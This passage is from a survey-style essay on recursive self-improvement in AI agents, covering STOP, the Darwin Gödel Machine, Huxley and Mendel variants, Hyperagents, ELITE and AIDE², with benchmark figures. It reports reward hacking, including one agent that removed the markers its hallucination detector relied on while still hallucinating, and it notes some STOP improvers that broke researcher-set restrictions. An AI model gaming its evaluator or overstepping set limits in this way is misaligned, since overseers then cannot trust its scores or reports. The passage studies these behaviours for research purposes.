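This is a much weaker guarantee than the Gödel machine's. The test compares two versions on a chosen score, without accounting for what either would lead to later. Like EURISKO's protected layer of code, the evaluator and the record of the error budget must be protected from changes by the system. Wu and colleagues also proved that if the evidence available for each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even if the system runs forever.

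In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) present TRUST, a method that limits the share of accepted changes that do harm, so a few errors are tolerable if there are many good changes. They tested it on agents that revised their own scaffolds for question answering, reading comprehension and programming. When a greedy gate accepted any change that raised the score, 45.6% of accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Two versions of the method from Wu and colleagues accepted just three changes in 60 runs, with only 200 validation examples.

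The final scores were closer than these error rates suggest. TRUST gained 24.8 percentage points on average, while the greedy gate gained 23.6. TRUST's main advantage was stability. Its largest drop during a run averaged almost zero, compared with about 5 points for the greedy gate. The formal guarantee is weaker than the measured results. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, it allows an average of up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the true score by 10 points or more, and it depends on an assumption about the bias from reusing test examples. The procedure that proposed changes was fixed, so the experiment did not test whether the agents became better at making improvements.

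Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies a similar gate with a fixed error budget to coding agents. Out of 52 programming tasks, the whole system solved four more than a control version did when both used one strong model, and five more when both used another. The underlying models were frozen, and Sengupta notes that such gates can only choose among behaviors the model already produces.

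A statistical gate can't check whether the score is the right measure. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that raise the result of a limited test at every step while true performance falls. Better statistics would not help, because the improvement in the score is real.

### Could modern theorem provers license self-changes?

Automatic theorem proving has improved greatly since 2003. The AI system Goedel-Architect writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It solves 99.2% of the competition-style mathematics problems in the miniF2F test set. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. They built a Lean agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and methods. Over 15 generations, its success rate on 244 held-out problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%.

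Lean checked the agent's answers to the mathematics problems, so every proof that counted was correct, but nobody proved that any of the rewrites would help. An agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the starting agent.

Other projects use proofs to enforce safety rules. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent can use a tool only if it attaches a proof that the action respects a contract. Finding the proof may take a long search, but checking it is much easier. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an agent framework with a machine-checked safety core, which limits what self-modification can affect. Such rules can block safe actions whose proofs are too long, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out. A proof that a change is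 safe also doesn't show that it is useful.

No published system seems to use a modern prover the way a Gödel machine would, to prove that rewriting itself is worthwhile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest in theory. It proves that a scheme for introspective self-improvement is equivalent to the Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee, so the scheme also needs the same kind of proof before each change.

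The hardest part now is probably stating what to prove. The mail machine had a short definition of spam and known limits on speed. A language model with billions of weights has no comparable set of axioms from which a prover could work out how editing its scaffold would affect its performance on future tasks. Wu and colleagues also consider the main difficulty to be finding a suitable mathematical model and proof for a complex learning system.

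## The Self-Taught Optimizer: an improver applied to its own code

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) took a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs and ran it on its own code. They used test scores instead of proofs to choose which version to keep. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agents, describes STOP as a minimal form of the loop central to work on recursive self-improvement.

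### The seed improver

STOP starts from a program of about twenty lines called the seed improver. Its inputs are some code to improve, a function that scores such code, and a language model. Zelikman and colleagues printed it in full, and it does the following:

1. It builds a prompt from the code and the text of the scoring function. The prompt asks the model for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial".
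2. It sends the same prompt several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the replies differ.
3. It extracts the code from each reply and scores it.
4. It returns the version with the highest score.

### One round of the recursion

Let I(u, s, L) be the program that improver I returns when given a scoring function u, a program s to improve, and a language model L. If s is a slow sorting program and u measures speed, I(u, s, L) should be a faster sorting program.

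An improver is a program too, so it can take the place of s. It then needs a scoring function for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used this one, which they called the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The sum runs over n tasks, each with its own u and s. In words, the improver gets n ordinary programs to work on, and its score is the average score of the programs it returns. Each round of STOP is then:

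I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The previous improver appears twice because it both makes the changes and is the code that changes.

To illustrate one round with invented numbers, suppose two tasks each start from a program whose guesses are right 50% of the time, and the seed improver I(0) has a meta-utility of 60%.

1. I(0) puts its own code and a description of û into the prompt and asks for four new versions.
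2. It calls û to score each one. Version A keeps its three best attempts and asks the model to refine them. On the two tasks it returns programs that score 66% and 70%, so û(A) = 68%.
3. Version B only rewords the prompt and scores 60%. Version C changes random characters and scores 50%. Version D crashes and scores 0.
4. I(0) returns A, which becomes I(1).

In the next round, I(1) works on its own code. It keeps its three best attempts at a new improver and refines them, which I(0) could not do. I(0) compares the new versions only with one another, so it would have returned the best of the four even if all of them had scored below 60%.

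### What can change and what cannot

In STOP, the current improver replaces the fixed outer procedure of meta-learning. Its code generates candidates, compares them and chooses the best one, and the next improver can do any of these steps differently. People still set the tasks, the meta-utility, the limits on model calls and the number of rounds.

The model's weights never change. Zelikman and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and write that STOP is therefore "not full recursive self-improvement".

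The meta-utility measures how well an improver works on ordinary programs, but in STOP the improver must also be good at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that an improver good at the first task would be good at the second. Measuring the second ability directly seems circular, since a good improver of improvers is one that produces good improvers of improvers. They avoided this circularity in a slightly different version of the method. A computer flips a coin that comes up heads with probability λ. On heads, it scores the improver on ordinary tasks. On tails, it runs the improver on its own code and flips again for the new improver. With λ = 1/2, the original improver gets half the weight in the average score, its successor a quarter, the next one an eighth, and so on. Like the Gödel machine's utility, this score counts what a program's descendants achieve. It also takes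 more computation, and STOP used the simpler score.

### Results with GPT-4

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each instance has a hidden set of positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 1011001010 has the label 1. The program is given 100 labelled strings, a few with the wrong label, and has to label 20 new ones. There are only 1,024 possible sets, so a program with enough time to check them all would nearly always find the right one. The starting program used simple random sampling.

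Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and tested the improvers on 50 new instances of the parity puzzle. Average accuracy rose over the first three rounds. Each round took about 3,000 calls to the model. While rewriting the improver, GPT-4 received placeholders instead of the puzzle, so it could not tailor the improver to parity.

They then took one of the better improvers, from a run of four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks without changing it further. This table gives the scores of the starting programs and of the programs that each improver produced from them:

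| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

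The improved version did better on all five, though only barely on the assignment problem, so its improvements were not specific to parity puzzles.

Part of the advantage may have come from making more attempts. The seed improver requests one batch of replies, while the improved one requests three, each with a different degree of randomness. On the parity task, the seed improver scored 61%, and a handwritten improver that used all its allowed calls to build on its best attempt scored 64.2%. The same problem affects later work. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that in many settings, overfitting or extra computation at run time explained a large share of the gains from automatic scaffold changes.

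Zelikman and colleagues still tested STOP's improver more directly than most studies do. They ran the old and new improvers on the same starting programs with the same limits on model calls. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure and found that only four compared an earlier and a later version from the same start on the same budget. But Zelikman and colleagues did not report whether a later improver was better than the seed at rewriting improvers.

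### Search strategies that GPT-4 reinvented

The seed improver tries once and picks the best result. GPT-4 replaced this with several well-known search methods:

- Beam search, the most common, keeps a few of the best attempts and builds on each. Tree of Thoughts, a similar method for guiding language models, appeared after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.
- Genetic algorithms combine and mutate programs. Many of GPT-4's versions changed random characters, which almost never works, but some had the language model do the combining and mutating.
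- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program in order to escape a dead end. It accepts a drop of d in the score with probability e^(−d/T), and T falls over time. A drop of 0.1 has a 90% chance of acceptance when T = 1 and a 37% chance when T = 0.1.
- Other improvers worked on one function of a program at a time, or treated the choice of what to try next as a slot-machine problem like the ones that RL² learned to play.

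STOP did not keep every strategy that GPT-4 proposed. The strategies were all standard methods that were probably described in GPT-4's training data, and Zelikman and colleagues accept that GPT-4 did not invent them. In their view, the novelty was in automatically finding these methods and applying them to the model's own scaffold. AutoML-Zero also rediscovered known techniques, but without a model that could have learned them from its training data.

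The ideas became less ambitious over the rounds. Later changes tended to refine the existing approach, for instance by storing scores to avoid recomputing them. Among the exceptions, one improver began alternating between cautious and more random attempts at its seventh revision, and at the eighth it started tracking which kind had led to more improvements.

Some of the generated improvers violated restrictions the researchers had set. An early version of the evaluator's scoring code was also faulty and gave one program an accuracy of over 1,000%.

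### The same loop with weaker models

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Average performance fell over the rounds with both models. Only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more.

GPT-3.5 initially scored higher than GPT-4 with the seed improver, 65% to 61%, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time. The initial score therefore did not predict which model would do better at improving the improver.

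GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers did little harm to the short programs in the test but damaged their own, longer code. One strategy replaced pieces of text at random in a few lines. If each line had a hypothetical 3% chance of damage, a five-line program would stay intact 86% of the time, but a twenty-line improver only 54%. Such an improver can get a tolerable meta-utility and then ruin its own code in the next round, so the assumption that skill at improving other programs carries over to self-improvement failed here.

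Other runs got stuck when most changes made things worse and an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged scored highest. That improver then returned itself unchanged in every later round. Mixtral's performance declined more slowly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

The same loop helped with one model and hurt with two others, so STOP needed a model with some minimum ability. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a seed AI needs intelligence before self-improvement becomes useful. It also shows that feedback can amplify harm as well as gains, since a damaged improver makes worse changes in the next round.

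Three models and one main task are too few to locate the threshold. Part of the decline came from STOP's design, because the seed improver never compared new versions with the current one. If it had, the runs with GPT-3.5 would probably have stalled instead of getting worse, but progress would still have required a model that was better at programming.

### What later systems changed

These results come from 2023 models, and later systems have changed both the loop and the models. *Self-Harness* (2026) presents a method that accepts a change to an agent's scaffold only after checking that the change has not broken anything that worked before. Three recent models each used the method to improve their own scaffolds on three benchmarks, and success on held-out tasks rose in all nine cases. Some coding agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite a whole agent instead of one short program.

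Another change is to keep many improvers instead of one. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a population of optimizers that rewrite one another. It has several optimizers work on the same programs and ranks them by the results, as chess ratings rank players. On three geometry problems, it reached higher peak scores than a fixed handwritten optimizer with the same computing budget. The best evolved optimizer, frozen and used alone, often beat the handwritten one on two of the problems but did worse on the third.

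*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a comparison closer to the one missing from STOP. An original improver and a rewritten one each worked on the same already improved system with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. This is a second-order gain, though measured on only one system and at one budget.

Models now seem well able to improve a scaffold by rewriting it. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models from mid-2026 each rewrite the scaffold of an agent that ran on a fixed model. The agent's score on 448 held-out tasks rose from 29.7 by 6.2 points with the least successful model, Gemma-4-31B, and by 16.6 with the most successful, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold scored 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a set of scaffolds designed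 by people, and beat them on general tasks.

Most of the improvement was in search tasks, where the agent started without web tools, while office tasks barely improved. The models also didn't rewrite their own scaffold, so this tests their skill as improvers but not self-application.

In STOP, the same model writes the new improver and then answers that improver's prompts. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated these roles by having one model update a scaffold and another use it. Changing the model that wrote the updates made a difference of at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the model that used them mattered more. On a set of software problems, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points from updated scaffolds, the stronger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3, and Claude Opus 4.6, which already solved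 most of the problems, gained 2.6. On another benchmark, weak models often failed to open the new instructions or stopped following them partway through.

Huang and colleagues found much larger differences between the models that wrote the changes. Their models could rewrite the scaffold's code, including its tools. The models in Lin and colleagues' study edited only prompts, memories and written procedures, which is probably an easier task.

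The minimum ability also depends on what the model has to improve. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with one billion weights often turned correct answers into wrong ones when it revised its own work, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of feedback. But other studies the paper cites found that models with 1.5 or 3 billion weights could improve themselves, so there is no single minimum model size.

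## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: coding agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a complete coding agent, including its tools, prompts and working methods, whereas STOP rewrote a program of about twenty lines. It also keeps many versions of the agent instead of only the latest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named the system partly after Schmidhuber's proof-based design. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help, so they tested each new version on programming tasks instead.

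The agent is a folder of Python code that calls a frozen language model, so only the scaffold changes. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that such changes are typically easier to undo than updates to the model's weights.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent is deliberately simple. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which can only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. An archive stores this agent and every working agent that descends from it. Each round then goes as follows:

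1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request for a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt another 140.
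5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is partly random. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here, a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solved 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

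The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### What the agents gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. Three separate Polyglot runs gave similar results.

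Many of the changes are ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file and to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and use a language model to pick the best solution.

Some of these changes helped with other models and tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of its original model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% on Polyglot, compared with 35.6% for the first agent using that model.

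To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The Polyglot figures here are for a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
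| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change could spoil everything that followed, and the system made almost no progress. The version without self-improvement is the most relevant to a seed AI. Its improver never changed, yet it gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. The difference came from letting improved agents edit themselves.

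In the full system, where agents edited themselves, 51.3% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. This suggests the later agents had become better at making improvements, at least in that they broke their own code less often.

The comparison did not control for cost. The versions ran for the same number of rounds, but a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. The editors also worked on different parents once the runs had diverged, so nobody compared an early and a late agent on the same code with the same budget. AIDE², a later system, provides a more direct test.

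### An agent that gamed its score

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce hallucination, meaning output that reports an action the model never took, such as running a test. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect these false reports, but it still hallucinated.

This resembles what EURISKO's heuristic H59 did, because in both cases the program could change something its evaluator relied on. The Darwin Gödel Machine records every edit, so people can trace how an agent came to score well, but somebody still has to inspect the record.

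The coding experiments carried a similar risk. When o1 proposed an improvement, its input included the hidden tests for a failed task, so it could have suggested building the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The improvement on a different benchmark is further evidence against it.

### Is a better programmer a better self-improver?

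The Darwin Gödel Machine measures how well an agent solves programming tasks, not how well it improves agents. The assumption is that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at modifying itself, because its design is a program and changing that design is a programming task.

But this covers only part of the work. An improver must also decide what to change, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 does most of this using a fixed prompt. An agent could become excellent at adding features without getting better at choosing them. In STOP's earlier runs with GPT-3.5, skill at improving other programs did not carry over to self-improvement.

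The assumption is even weaker outside programming. If the task were writing poems, the highest-scoring agents would write good poems, but there would be little reason to expect them to edit Python well.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

If the assumption held closely, agents with high scores would usually have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

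Some changes probably raise an agent's score without helping with later edits. For example, an agent that makes five attempts at every task may solve more tasks but be no better at changing its own code. A cleaner editing tool might add little to the score at first but make many later changes easier. Chance also makes the score a less reliable measure of how well an agent can improve its own code. If an agent solves half of all tasks on average, its score on a sample of 60 will typically be off by about six percentage points.

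The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure is:

C = S/(S + F)

S and F are the numbers of successful and failed task attempts by all the agents in the clade. Suppose agents A and B have three children each, and every agent attempts 60 tasks. A solves 30 and B solves 24, but A's children solve 24 each and B's children solve 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A because its own score is higher, 50% against 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B because its clade has solved 123 of 240 tasks, or 51%, whereas A's has solved 102, or 42.5%.

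To allow for uncertainty, the system draws a random number for each agent from a range around C and edits the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when the clade has had few tests and narrow when it has had many, so a promising new line has a chance of being edited before much evidence has built up.

The Darwin Gödel Machine puts every working child through the same first batch of tasks, however badly it is doing, while the Huxley version runs one task at a time and concentrates on agents that look good. It creates another agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

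The clade measure predicted future success better. Its correlation with the best later result was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even though Wang and colleagues left out the tests most closely tied to that result. The Huxley version's final agents were only slightly better than the Darwin version's. Both versions started from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests, the Huxley version reached 56.7% and the Darwin version 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%.

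The saving in computing time was much clearer. The Huxley version needed 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the original, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of the saving came from running tests and edits in parallel.

In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent solved 40.1% of tasks from a related set that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same model.

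Wang and colleagues also proved that a system given the exact eventual performance of each agent's descendants could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system can only estimate the descendants' performance from a limited number of tests, so it does not have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

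The clade measure is also still based entirely on task scores. It better predicts where the search will succeed, but it doesn't isolate an agent's skill as an improver. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so an agent with a good basic design could have successful descendants without being especially good at editing.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026) tries to make the fixed step that decides what to change editable. It shares its first author with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself.

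Both parts start out simple. The task agent sends its input to a frozen language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of rounds left, and may change any part of the code. No separate model chooses which feature to add. The archive and the choice of parents work much as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

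Hyperagents improved at coding about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the earlier system's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This was a reasonable result, since Hyperagents had no instructions written specifically for coding.

Two other kinds of task tested the idea better. In paper review, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced by writing reward functions that would make the robot walk forward. In the final test, they had to write one that would make it raise its body as high as possible.

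Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times for 100 rounds, working on both kinds of task at once. These are the median scores on held-out tests, where higher is better:

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
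| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. A coin toss would have been right about half the time, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to give a usable answer. The final score still beat the 0.630 of an existing human-designed reviewing agent.

In the robot task, the hand-adapted Darwin version often just made the robot stand tall, whereas hyperagents almost always made it jump, which got it higher. But the overall differences between the two systems were not statistically significant in either task. The main advantage of hyperagents was that nobody had to rewrite the improvement procedure for each new subject.

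The meta agents built tools for their own use, including one that recorded every generation's score and calculated whether results were improving, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining the two. According to a later entry, the next changes had gone too far, and the reviewer was now accepting 94% of papers.

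### Did the meta agents become better improvers?

Better task scores aren't enough to establish this, so Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the finished runs and had them do an unfamiliar job, producing agents that grade solutions to math olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds and could not change itself. Its score was the gain in accuracy on held-out solutions from the first task agent to the best one it produced.

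The original meta agent and the agents from the hand-adapted Darwin runs both had a median gain of 0.0, while hyperagents from the paper and robot runs gained 0.630.

This result alone could have come from useful code in the task agents that moved with them. Zhang and colleagues therefore transferred each part separately:

| What they transferred | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
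| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Comparing the first and third rows is close to the test proposed for the spam-filter tuner. An old and a new improver started from the same task agent, had the same number of rounds and worked on a subject neither had seen. The new improver did much better, which is a second-order gain.

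The original meta agent was a weak baseline, however. The first task agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that. The transferred meta agents came from runs that had included the same formatting problem in paper review. Some of what they had learned may have been how to get an answer accepted, which is useful but much narrower than a general ability to make improvements.

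A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience led to a score of 0.640 and those starting from scratch led to 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave the system a faster start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the score the system could eventually reach.

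Improving a strong design was harder. Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people designed for this benchmark. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Several parts of the system stayed fixed throughout the main experiments:

- the weights of the language models
- the set of tasks
- the way of evaluating agents
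- the rule for choosing parents

In preliminary experiments, the agents could revise the last of these. They could not see the held-out tests and so could not copy the answers, but they could still have learned to exploit the training scores.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The transfer experiment compared each initial meta agent with only one later version, which can show that the improver got better but not that its improvement was accelerating. Showing acceleration would require a longer series in which successive improvers made progress at an increasing rate.

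### Learning more from each failure

The Darwin and Huxley machines usually base an edit on one failed attempt at one task. The failure might come from a general weakness in the agent or from an oddity of that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Darwin design's archive and adds two ways to tell these causes apart, using the records already in it.

One method compares the same agent's attempts at different tasks. Suppose the agent failed two tasks, one that required finding the right file, running tests and handling a timeout, and another that required running tests and editing two files. A fault in how the agent runs tests would explain both failures, so it is a good first thing to check. The other method compares attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches of the family tree. If only one succeeded, the agent that failed looks for a useful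 behavior in the successful attempt and builds it into its own code.

Both versions in the main comparison used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, started with the same agent and had 200 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel version improved from 68.3% to 78.3% and the Huxley version to 73.3%. The gap was larger on Polyglot, where the Mendel version rose from 50.8% to 93.2% and the Huxley version to 77.9%. The Mendel version's Polyglot score dropped to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between branches.

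Liu and colleagues also tested the Polyglot agents on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel version's success rate was 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the starting agent, while the Huxley version's fell to 13.3%. They could do only a few independent runs, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

With Qwen3.6, the agent solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks before editing itself, whereas the best agent in the 2025 Darwin experiment solved 50.0%. The task samples were not identical, but better models probably account for more of the progress between the two studies than better self-editing methods do.

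### Improving without trying the tasks

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the loop. Its system, ELITE, reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular limitation. It implements each one separately, starting from the current agent. It inspects the seven resulting programs, identifies which new features are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the current one if it passes automatic checks that it runs properly.

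Ren and colleagues compared this with the two earlier methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model in each. The Darwin and Huxley versions used results on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. ELITE used none, and the other two benchmarks were new to all three:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
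| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

The earlier methods improved greatly on the tasks used to guide them but hardly at all on others, which suggests that their agents had adapted to those tasks. The Huxley version's decline on SWE-bench Pro in the Mendel study fits this. The agents in the first Darwin experiment transferred better, perhaps because their starting agent lacked tools so basic that almost any sensible change helped on all tasks.

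ELITE still needed evaluation. A language model judged which changes belonged together, and automatic checks confirmed that the modified program worked. Without the checks, the average score across the three benchmarks was 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks could not confirm that a program was better, and some accepted changes lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE scored a few points below the other methods on SWE-bench Pro but again beat them on the two new benchmarks.

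*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a method between testing everything and testing nothing, which scores code edits before running them. Ren and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the criteria for judging agents evolve along with the agents. Hyperagents kept those criteria fixed. Letting them change makes progress harder to measure, since a higher score may only mean that the criteria have become easier to meet.

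## AIDE²: testing whether an improved agent is a better improver

AIDE² is a system that rewrites an AI research agent, a program that improves other code by experimenting with it. After the system had produced several better versions, its developers at Weco AI gave one of them the job of rewriting agents and compared it with the agent that had done the job before. Srikanth and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the rewritten agents were clearly better at research tasks, but they could not tell whether the one they tested was better at rewriting agents.

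### Two loops

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise. If the task is to improve a spam filter, the agent might edit the filter's training program, run it, check the filter's accuracy on one set of messages and try again. It stops after spending a fixed dollar budget on model calls and computing. It then chooses one of its solutions, and the system scores that solution on private data, such as messages the agent has never seen.

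In the outer loop, another agent does the same kind of work on the research agent's own code:

1. The system runs the starting agent on every task and records its grade.
2. The outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one so far.
3. The rewritten agent works on every task, with the same budgets as the agents before it.
4. The system grades it. If the grade is the highest yet, this agent becomes the one to rewrite next.
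5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat a set number of times, and the system returns the agent with the highest grade.

The grade of agent a is its average private score:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂ₜ)

T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution the agent chose on task t, and r_priv is that solution's score on the private data. An agent with private scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks gets a grade of 0.7. The system runs each task several times and averages the results to reduce the effect of luck.

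Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. The private data makes it harder to succeed by overfitting to the visible score. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the best agent on the visible score.

Each task involved training a machine learning model, solving an optimization puzzle like those in programming contests, or improving another agent's scaffold. The scaffold tasks resemble the outer agent's own job, so the grade partly measures the skill an improver needs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, tested its agents only on ordinary programming.

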